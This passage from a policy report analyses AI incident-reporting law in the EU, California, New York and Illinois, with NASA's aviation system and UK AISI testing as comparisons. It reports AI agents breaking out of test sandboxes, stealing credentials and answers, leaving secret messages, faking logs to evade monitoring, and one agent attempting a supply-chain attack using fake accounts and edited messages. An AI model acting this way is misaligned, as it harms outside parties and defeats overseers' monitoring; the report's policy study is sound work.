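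Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and it is easy to overlook. *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists only the other three kinds of incident. An earlier version of the bill covered more events that had caused no harm. According to the committee's analysis, the bill's supporters answered opponents' concerns by narrowing some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

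The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report can be very short. Under the text the California Legislature passed, it must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public. It may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, if one is ever adopted.

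Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, they must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. This gives officials some regular paperwork even in a year without incidents, but a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a duty of this kind, without minimum requirements for the assessment, rewards companies for skipping the assessment or doing it badly.

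California's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum penalty would be €300 million for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version tied reports to the death or serious injury of 100 people or to $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report, which is less time than California allows. It also said that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would oversee developers, and that penalties could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

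Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Arnold and Llerena found that it defines critical safety incidents the same way California and New York do. The law also makes developers hire outside safety auditors, which no other state had required, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

| Law | Recipient | First report due | Highest penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
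| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | Member states set it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Cal OES; police or another authority if there is imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 |
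| New York RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1m, then $3m | 1 January 2027 |

Because the three states share a definition, an event that falls outside it in California will usually fall outside it in the other two. A company would then have no duty to report it to any of them.

### The Hugging Face break-in under the EU rules

The break-in at Hugging Face is a difficult case for all these laws because it hurt nobody and the models were being tested. The EU's clause on death and health clearly does not apply, and its clause on critical infrastructure almost certainly doesn't either. A platform for sharing AI models probably doesn't count as critical infrastructure, and the disruption was not irreversible, since Hugging Face itself shut down the intrusion.

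The clause on fundamental rights is harder to rule out. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a theft of personal data could involve an infringement. However, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names suggested links to hacking tests. The agents also took credentials, and a credential that identifies a person can count as personal data. Even if personal data was stolen, the definition does not specify whether the infringement would be OpenAI's, for the theft, or Hugging Face's, for weak security. Gomez, Harré and colleagues argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026) that developers can't use this clause as a trigger until someone has listed the relevant obligations and worked out what an infringement would look like in a developer's data.

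Whether the property clause applies depends on what "serious harm" means. Hugging Face had to spend money investigating, rebuilding systems and replacing credentials, but the Act doesn't set an amount above which a loss is serious.

On the Act's definition alone, OpenAI probably had nothing to report. The Code seems to require a report, since autonomous agents that steal credentials and enter another company's production systems have surely committed a serious cybersecurity breach. But the two texts are hard to reconcile, because the Code sets deadlines for serious incidents, and a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four harms in the Act's definition.

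On a narrow reading, the five-day deadline applies only when a breach has also caused one of those harms, which would exclude the Hugging Face case. On a broad reading, signatories have promised to report serious breaches whatever the consequences. The broad reading makes the category more useful, because a breach that killed someone or shut down a power grid would already have its own deadline. But a voluntary code cannot enlarge a statutory duty, and a company facing a fine would make that argument.

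The models' status also makes it unclear whether Article 55, which covers providers of general-purpose models, applies. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, but the research model that did most of the work was not. The Commission thinks the Act can cover models that are being tested.

### The same break-in under California's definition

SB 53's clause on weights does not apply, since the agents were after test answers and nobody was injured. Gomez and colleagues describe that clause as also covering property damage, but the committee's analysis and the text that Sidhu and colleagues quote mention only death and bodily injury. The loss-of-control clause does not apply either, because nobody was injured, and people could also dispute whether the incident was a loss of control. In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*,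 Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to the phrase "loss of human control" because the models were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them with the access it had provided.

The clause on catastrophic risk comes closer to applying, because the break-in was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the loss of five datasets is far below that threshold.

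That leaves the deception clause, which has three parts. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI might meet each part but were far from sure that it met all three. On deception, they noted that the models had used stolen answers and bypassed restrictions. But the models could equally have been using every available means to solve a task, and nothing public showed that they had tried to hide it.

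Stronger evidence came out on 26 August, when the research organisation METR published its account of the attack. Mission Local reports that, according to METR, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs look much more like deception aimed at a developer's monitoring than the earlier evidence did.

SB 53 excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill, so Arnold and Llerena think the requirement that the deception occur outside such an evaluation is arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The exclusion appears only in the deception clause, so a test that killed someone would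 still be reportable.

Arnold and Llerena think the last part, a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk of disaster a little, and this incident was far from causing mass casualties. But the clause requires only a demonstration of the risk, and hundreds of agents attacking an outside company without being told to is fairly good evidence that a developer can lose control of a model with dangerous skills.

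California's officials took the narrow view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The agency later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow spoke 16 days before METR's findings came out, so he could not have considered the faked logs unless Cal OES had learned of them privately.

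### Deadlines and known filings

OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July 2026. If the clock started that day, the deadlines were as follows.

| Rule | Limit | Date | Did the break-in trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 21 July | No |
| Code, critical infrastructure | 2 days | 22 July | Almost certainly not |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 23 July | Not yet in force |
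| Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July | Yes on the broad reading |
| Code, death | 10 days | 30 July | No |
| Code, other serious harm | 15 days | 4 August | Doubtful |
| SB 53, any critical safety incident | 15 days | 4 August | Arguable; Cal OES said no |

If OpenAI had sent a first report under the Code on 25 July, its updates would have been due on 22 August, 19 September and every four weeks after that. The final report was due on 11 September if the incident counts as resolved on 13 July, when the activity inside Hugging Face ended, or on 25 October if it counts as resolved on 26 August, the date of OpenAI's technical account.

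The starting date is also open to dispute. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Mission Local reports that the company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. If an incident counts as discovered when staff first see something suspicious, the 15 days could have run out before the attack on Hugging Face began. If it counts as discovered only when the company understands what happened, a company that investigates slowly gets more time to report.

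No formal filing about the break-in is publicly known in Europe or California. OpenAI briefed European officials in July, but that briefing may not count as a report under the Code, which also requires updates and a final analysis. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". According to Mission Local, the law did not cover the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed either. When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

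OpenAI made its public statement on 21 July, before nearly all of the deadlines in the table. The reporting laws matter more for a company that would rather stay quiet, and such a company could have read SB 53 as Cal OES did and told nobody.

### Whether to report near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, or that caused much less than it might have. The break-in at Hugging Face was a near miss because it could have been far worse. The main disagreement about these laws is whether companies should have to report near misses.

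Supporters of wider reporting argue that serious harm is rare compared with minor incidents and near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18 per cent caused minor or temporary harm and 82 per cent caused none. Another estimate they cite puts near misses at up to 300 times as common as events with harm. A system that records only disasters would therefore miss most of the evidence about how they happen. Nobody knows whether the ratio for AI is similar, partly because nobody collects the reports.

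Arnold and Llerena argue that it often takes an investigation to learn whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event shows increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 makes these findings a condition for reporting, although reports are meant to prompt that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would instead require companies to report surprising events, meaning those that reveal unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or security failures. They would use narrow categories only for the more burdensome disclosures.

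Gomez and colleagues propose a shorter list of events that would be reportable even if they caused no harm: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. In these cases there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. For instance, a developer may know that someone stole its model but never learn what the thief did with it. Similarly, countries must already notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

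The researchers tried their full set of criteria on ten real or alleged incidents. The criteria identified a state-sponsored hacking campaign as needing an immediate international response, but excluded an alleged plot to use ricin, which the researchers classed as a near miss. The test is weak because it covered only ten cases, which the researchers chose themselves. The ricin result suggests that wider criteria can still miss events they are meant to catch.

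The main objection to wider reporting is the burden. Companies would spend time on paperwork during an emergency, and an agency that received thousands of trivial reports might overlook an important one. Wei and Heim accept that thresholds can be too low for this reason. But the only figures available do not suggest that an agency would receive that many reports. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the company had made 27 of these incidents public by the time of the lawsuit. Even if all the incidents in the complaint had happened within one year, an agency would have received fewer than two reports a week from OpenAI.

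The number could rise as companies look harder. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in ten evaluation runs. Lighter reporting requirements may be the answer to overload. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first, with details after the emergency, or periodic reports that combine less urgent events.

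Getting candid reports is a bigger problem than the volume of reports. People report fewer mistakes when they expect punishment for them, and Wei and Heim warn that companies afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. American aviation has a widely admired voluntary reporting system that encourages candour by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run it. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA can't use them for enforcement, with some exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA also runs a railway system modelled on it, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

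AI developers may behave more like the railways, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but expresses doubt that this will hold in practice. The bodies that receive reports under Article 55 and the RAISE Act are also regulators, which gives companies a reason to disclose only what the law requires.

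Some evidence also supports compulsory reporting. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that make companies notify state attorneys general of data breaches. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 per cent on average where such laws applied. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there failed to report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by 13 per cent in states that closed this gap. The study concerns consumer data, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI. Still, it shows that companies will use gaps in a definition, and the deception clause in SB 53 has several.

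A law could set its thresholds between the two extremes. The EU's rules for banks and other financial companies use numerical ones, such as an outage lasting more than 24 hours, affecting more than 100,000 clients or costing more than €100,000. Gomez and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, and would also let officials count related incidents together. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 provides for counting them together, and Schwab and colleagues found the same omission across the twenty jurisdictions they examined. Under SB 53, a hundred small break-ins with one cause would count as separate events, each below the threshold.

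Some harms, however, are too constant to report as separate incidents. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For harms like this, Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies report unusual changes in the rate, as banks do with fraud.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until after the governor signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. Because of the word "could", the requirement would cover near misses of the kind seen in July, though not the wider range of surprises that Arnold and Llerena have in mind.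 Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which OpenAI opposed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would already have covered the break-in. OpenAI made its new request in the last days of the legislative session and did not say whether it would monitor its models this way if the legislature failed to act.

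## What happens to incident reports once they are filed

Lowering the reporting threshold, as OpenAI asked California to do in August 2026, would send more reports to offices that have barely begun handling them. A report keeps an incident on an agency's agenda only if somebody acts on it, for instance by questioning the company or publishing a finding that outsiders can use. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that existing agencies could deal with many of the risks that reporting reveals, sometimes without new AI-specific powers. Those agencies can do so only if the reports reach them.

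### Cal OES

A developer in California files its report through a secure online portal, which members of the public can also use. Cal OES links to the portal from the web page of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which the Governor of California (2026) calls the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence. If the centre's staff also read the reports, they are well placed to judge a break-in by AI agents, but less well placed to judge a case in which a model helped somebody make a pathogen.

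At least one specialist, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES. He helped write *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 whose lead writer was Scott Singer. The report lists how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

The law leaves that choice almost entirely to the agency. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but the reporting section of the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, sets no deadline for the review and requires no action afterward. Cal OES does not have to reply to the developer or tell the attorney general, and the section gives it no power to demand more detail.

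Cal OES or the attorney general may pass an incident report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. They may also pass on whistleblower reports from employees.

This permission does not cover the summaries of internal-use risk assessments that large developers must submit, which Cal OES may show only to staff with a specific need to see them. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish the assessments, but legislators removed that requirement, according to a California Assembly analysis. Arnold and Llerena criticise such restrictions in state laws. They think assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information about national security, which is mainly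 the federal government's responsibility.

Incident reports are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request documents from state agencies. The exemption has no end date, so a journalist could not use the act to get a report even years after the developer fixed the problem. KQED contrasts this with California's data-breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose the breach. When a breach affects more than 500 Californians, the attorney general also posts the company's notice online.

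The public's main source of information will be an annual report that Cal OES must produce starting on 1 January 2027, with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. An earlier version of the bill required the attorney general to publish such a summary, according to another California Assembly analysis. The final text only requires Cal OES to send its report to the Legislature and the governor.

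The summary will probably become public anyway. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a column for a link to each edition, and Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* already lists many of the agency's other reports. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), publication is expected, as is a separate annual report from the attorney general on what whistleblowers have disclosed. The register lists due dates as far ahead as January 2038, so Cal OES will have to return to the subject every year whether or not AI is in the news.

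The first edition may contain very little. It covers only critical safety incidents, and Cal OES has said that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold. The best-known AI incident of 2026 could therefore be missing from California's official summary of the year. Cal OES must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The number of reports it has received is not public. If the number is zero, publishing that would still be useful, because legislators could compare it with the incidents in the news.

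CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that on 18 September, without waiting for the summary, Governor Newsom told Cal OES and the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. One task was to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The recommendations, released on 18 November, would expand reporting and let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

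Two standing agencies were still working on the July incidents four months later, as part of a broader review. CalMatters attributes the order to public alarm over hacks that the companies had themselves disclosed, so the agencies' reporting system does not explain the continued work. Newsom is also a likely presidential candidate. The first annual summary will show whether the reporting system can prompt official work without that pressure.

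### The AI Office

The AI Office has more power to follow up on reports than the agency that receives them in California. It can demand documents and open proceedings, and signatories of the Code of Practice must keep sending updates until they have resolved the incident, so reports stay open longer in Europe than in California, at least on paper.

The public has no right to regular information about these reports. The AI Act does not require an annual summary of those that developers of general-purpose models file, and Article 78 obliges officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. People in the EU can request the reports under a 2001 regulation on public access to Commission documents, whereas reports in California are automatically secret. But the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there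 is an overriding public interest. Article 78 also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed suitable agreements. Arnold and Llerena point out that American officials could get information this way before most of their own laws provided it.

One filing is publicly known. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report about DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, four outside researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used the wiki as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. The agents stored results, exchanged links and answers, and left hints for later agents. Some tried to get round their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site. The researchers counted 14,666 edits to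 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents.

Regnier said that the Commission was examining the report and was in close contact with OpenAI, but he declined to say when the report had arrived. Without the date, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met the Code's deadline. They also can't tell whether the reporting duty gave officials early notice of the incident, before the researchers' findings made it public, or mainly gave the AI Office a company's account of something already in the news.

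OpenAI filed a report even though agents that fill a wiki with notes do not obviously cause any of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. It may have read its duty broadly or reported as a precaution. The text of the report would show which, but it is not public.

Two months later, in November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, spoke to journalists in Lisbon. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she said the companies had reported incidents of this kind to the AI Office, but the Commission still did not have the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

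One reason, according to Virkkunen, is that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Another is probably the law's design. Each report under the Code covers one incident, and developers decide which incidents qualify, so adding up the reports would not give the total number of incidents. Virkkunen's statement that companies always have to report an incident is broader than the Act's definition. If officials expect reports of every escape while companies report only what they think the law covers, the office will keep learning of cases from the newspapers.

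### New York and the public record

New York's reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Hochul's office has said that the new office will also assess large developers and issue annual reports.

The department supervises banks and insurers, and already has experience making companies report. Since 2017, its cybersecurity rules have required financial companies to notify it of serious breaches within 72 hours, and its examiners inspect those companies. In 2021 it fined a mortgage lender $1.5 million after an examination uncovered an unreported breach. Cal OES has no comparable routine for checking for incidents that AI developers fail to report. New York's advantage will depend on whether the new office adopts the department's practices and gets examiners who understand AI models.

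As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known count or list of the reports received by Cal OES or the AI Office. The best public records come from outside government. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects press articles about each case. Its material on the Hugging Face break-in includes a Reuters story reporting that the same agent had compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs. Anyone can search such a database, and it can name companies, but it will not include incidents the press never covered.

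The gap extends beyond Europe and the United States. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports an assessment of 24 countries, led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used public information up to the end of August 2026, so it could have missed confidential arrangements.

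### NASA's reporting system for aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported it and United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

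The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA agreed to run it. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began taking reports in April 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send NASA a report about anything that seemed unsafe. At least two analysts with aviation experience read each report, and they may phone the sender for details. Once the report is anonymous, NASA date-stamps the slip with the sender's name on it and returns it as proof of filing.

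That slip is valuable. If the FAA later finds that the sender broke a rule, it will normally not impose a fine or suspension, provided that the person:

- filed within ten days;
- broke the rule inadvertently;
- had not broken another in the previous five years.

The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

When analysts see an urgent hazard, such as confusing lights at an airport, they alert the FAA or whoever can fix it. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, and a public, searchable database of what the senders wrote, without their names. The system has recently received around 100,000 reports a year, far more than its staff can analyse in full. NASA warns that the totals do not measure how often something happens, because people choose whether to report and the FAA's protection encourages some reports more than others.

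ASRS has operated for fifty years, including long periods without a major American crash. It has never needed the general public's attention, because pilots, airlines and regulators find its output useful in their work whether or not there has been a recent accident. Its effect on safety is harder to establish because other safety measures were introduced around the same time. Shortly after the Dulles crash, for example, the FAA required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, which has probably prevented many similar accidents.

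The table compares what happens to a report in each system.

| Recipient | Who reports | What happens next | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Frontier developers; anyone else may | Staff must review developers' reports | A yearly anonymised summary, due from January 2027 and not yet issued |
| AI Office | Providers of models with systemic risk | Signatories of the Code send updates; the office can demand more | No regular publication; a spokesman confirmed one report |
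| New York's new office | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | The office assesses developers | Annual reports, according to the governor's office |
| NASA's ASRS | Individual aviation workers | Analysts read every report and send alerts | Anonymised accounts, a newsletter and a public database |

A pilot who admits a mistake to NASA also gets protection from punishment, whereas a developer that reports to Cal OES gets no protection from penalties under SB 53, although it can be fined for failing to report. AI company employees are more like the pilots, since SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against them and the attorney general will summarise their disclosures anonymously. But a whistleblower usually accuses an employer, which takes more courage than describing one's own error to a neutral agency.

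### What confidentiality hides

NASA publishes mistakes without identifying the people who made them. Cal OES's summary must be aggregated as well as anonymous, so readers may learn only how many incidents fell into each category.

Removing names also works less well in AI than in aviation. A pilot is one of hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models. If Cal OES described agents that left a test environment and searched another company's systems for the answers, informed readers would recognise OpenAI. To keep the developer anonymous, Cal OES would have to remove the details that make the case worth reading.

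Some details are worth keeping secret, at least for a while, because a new report may describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software, and an early description could have helped someone attack a similar service. The case for secrecy weakens once the company has repaired the flaw. Security researchers who find a flaw commonly give the manufacturer a fixed period, often 90 days, before they publish it. A reporting law could set a similar delay for incident reports, whereas SB 53 permanently exempts them from public-records law.

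The other concern about openness, as Arnold and Llerena note, is that a developer that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that says little. They would therefore let companies anonymise and combine some reports. They also value public discussion, and point out that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, asked many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face break-in. Those experts could ask them only because OpenAI and Hugging Face had described the break-in publicly.

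The best evidence on candour so far comes from OpenAI, which admitted more than 80 losses of control to the California attorney general's office, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). It had not made most of them public. OpenAI told officials more than it told the public, as defenders of confidentiality would expect, but the office was investigating it, so legal pressure may explain the difference better than trust does. The public learned the figure only because the state put it in a lawsuit. If OpenAI had sent the same information to Cal OES as incident reports, the public-records exemption would have covered it.

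Secrecy also makes it harder to keep officials' attention, because outsiders can't petition or sue over an event they have never heard of. The Natural Resources Defense Council could force EPA to act on lead because the harm was public knowledge and EPA conceded it. An organisation may not know that an AI agent has entered its systems, let alone that a developer has reported the incident to a state agency.

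Confidential reports can still sustain official work if the office receiving them has to act on them. The AI Office can at least question companies about what they sent, and it did so in November. California keeps reports confidential and requires almost no action on them, so a report there could get no further attention once an official has reviewed it.

American pilots can report a near miss to NASA in confidence, but when an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates, publishes the evidence and identifies the airline. It also recommends changes, and the Transportation Department must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to it. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires a comparable public investigation of an AI incident.

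## Government institutes that test AI models

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a detailed investigation of an AI incident in 2026, although no reporting law required it to. On 28 July it discovered that models it was testing had acted against real people on the internet. It published an account a week later and two larger studies of the same behaviour by the end of October.

A government testing institute usually has only one of the five means by which a standing body keeps an issue active: a budget for staff. Companies have no duty to send it reports, and it has no legal case to win or settle, but its staff can keep measuring the same thing over time.

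### How repeated testing holds attention

A testing institute runs much the same tests on each new model, so its staff have work whenever a company releases one, whether or not anything has gone wrong. They can also compare the results with earlier ones, which lets them consider an incident as part of a longer record.

UK AISI's repeated measurements of AI models' hacking ability are an example. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that models then succeeded at apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from under 10 per cent two years earlier. The length of hacking task they could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 the doubling had sped up and recent models had exceeded the earlier trend, according to the list of posts on UK AISI's website.

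On 21 July 2026 the institute published results on cheating, which it defined as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a task's goal. OpenAI announced the same day that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), published two days later, covered the break-in and cited the institute's findings that every model had tried to cheat at least some of the time and that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 12.6 per cent of tests. Because the institute must have run those tests before OpenAI's announcement, journalists could report that officials had already measured a milder version of what had just happened.

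The institute also chooses when to publish, which helps sustain attention in months with little AI news. But an agency can drop a deadline it set for itself more easily than one set by statute, and the US Environmental Protection Agency missed many of its statutory deadlines.

Institutes brief ministers too, but outsiders rarely see the briefings, so the best public evidence of their access to government is the jobs their people hold. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. Oliver Ilott, its founding director, left to become interim director general for AI in the department that houses the institute, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. People who know the test results therefore work close to those who make decisions, though this doesn't show that ministers act on what they hear.

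### UK AISI's remit, money and access

Rishi Sunak's government launched the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of its AI summit at Bletchley Park, and built it from a taskforce set up earlier that year. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, near the companies whose models it tests.

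In February 2025 the Labour government renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on security risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its research on loss of control over AI. In February 2026 it announced grants for 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making models act as people intend, from a fund that had reached £27 million.

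Mint's *AI oversight* calls UK AISI the best-funded agency of its kind, with £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million.

Companies give the institute generous access to their models, but this access is voluntary, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) makes clear. Its staff can test some models before release and switch off cyber classifiers, the filters that developers use to block hacking. For some models they can read the full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In 2026 they were also attacking the systems that leading companies use to monitor their own models, to find weaknesses.

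### The institute's own incident

UK AISI measures AI agents' hacking skill on cyber ranges, simulated networks that the agents have to break into. In late July its staff were comparing a new range with an older one, using seven models over 122 runs. They had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and turned off the classifiers. On the morning of 28 July the security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour.

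UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. About a fifth of Mythos 5's 43 runs therefore included an out-of-scope action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that others will install. It submitted a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and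 later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

The 19 actions were not equally serious. OpenAI's model took two of them. In one, OpenAI says, the model made a server in the test environment reachable from the internet, with attack code on it for software in the range. The setup didn't work, and there is no evidence that anyone's system contacted the server.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody was monitoring the runs live, and it went unnoticed until a general security alert caught it three days later. The institute accepted part of the blame. It had not told the agents to stay within the range or to avoid deceiving people, and it admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had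 the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

This account is candid, but the institute is describing its own mistake. It asked METR, which had also examined the Hugging Face attack, for an independent review, and later began sharing the transcripts with METR.

### Turning the incident into a test

The August report described what had happened on one task. For its next study, the institute turned the incident into a test that it could run on any model. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used a model to write 100 scenarios. In each one, an agent faced a hard hacking challenge with a list of permitted targets, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated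 the network, GitHub and the human maintainers, so no real systems were involved.

The researchers ran each scenario five times with OpenAI's classifiers off. GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 6 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5, which they tested on fewer scenarios, tried in none.

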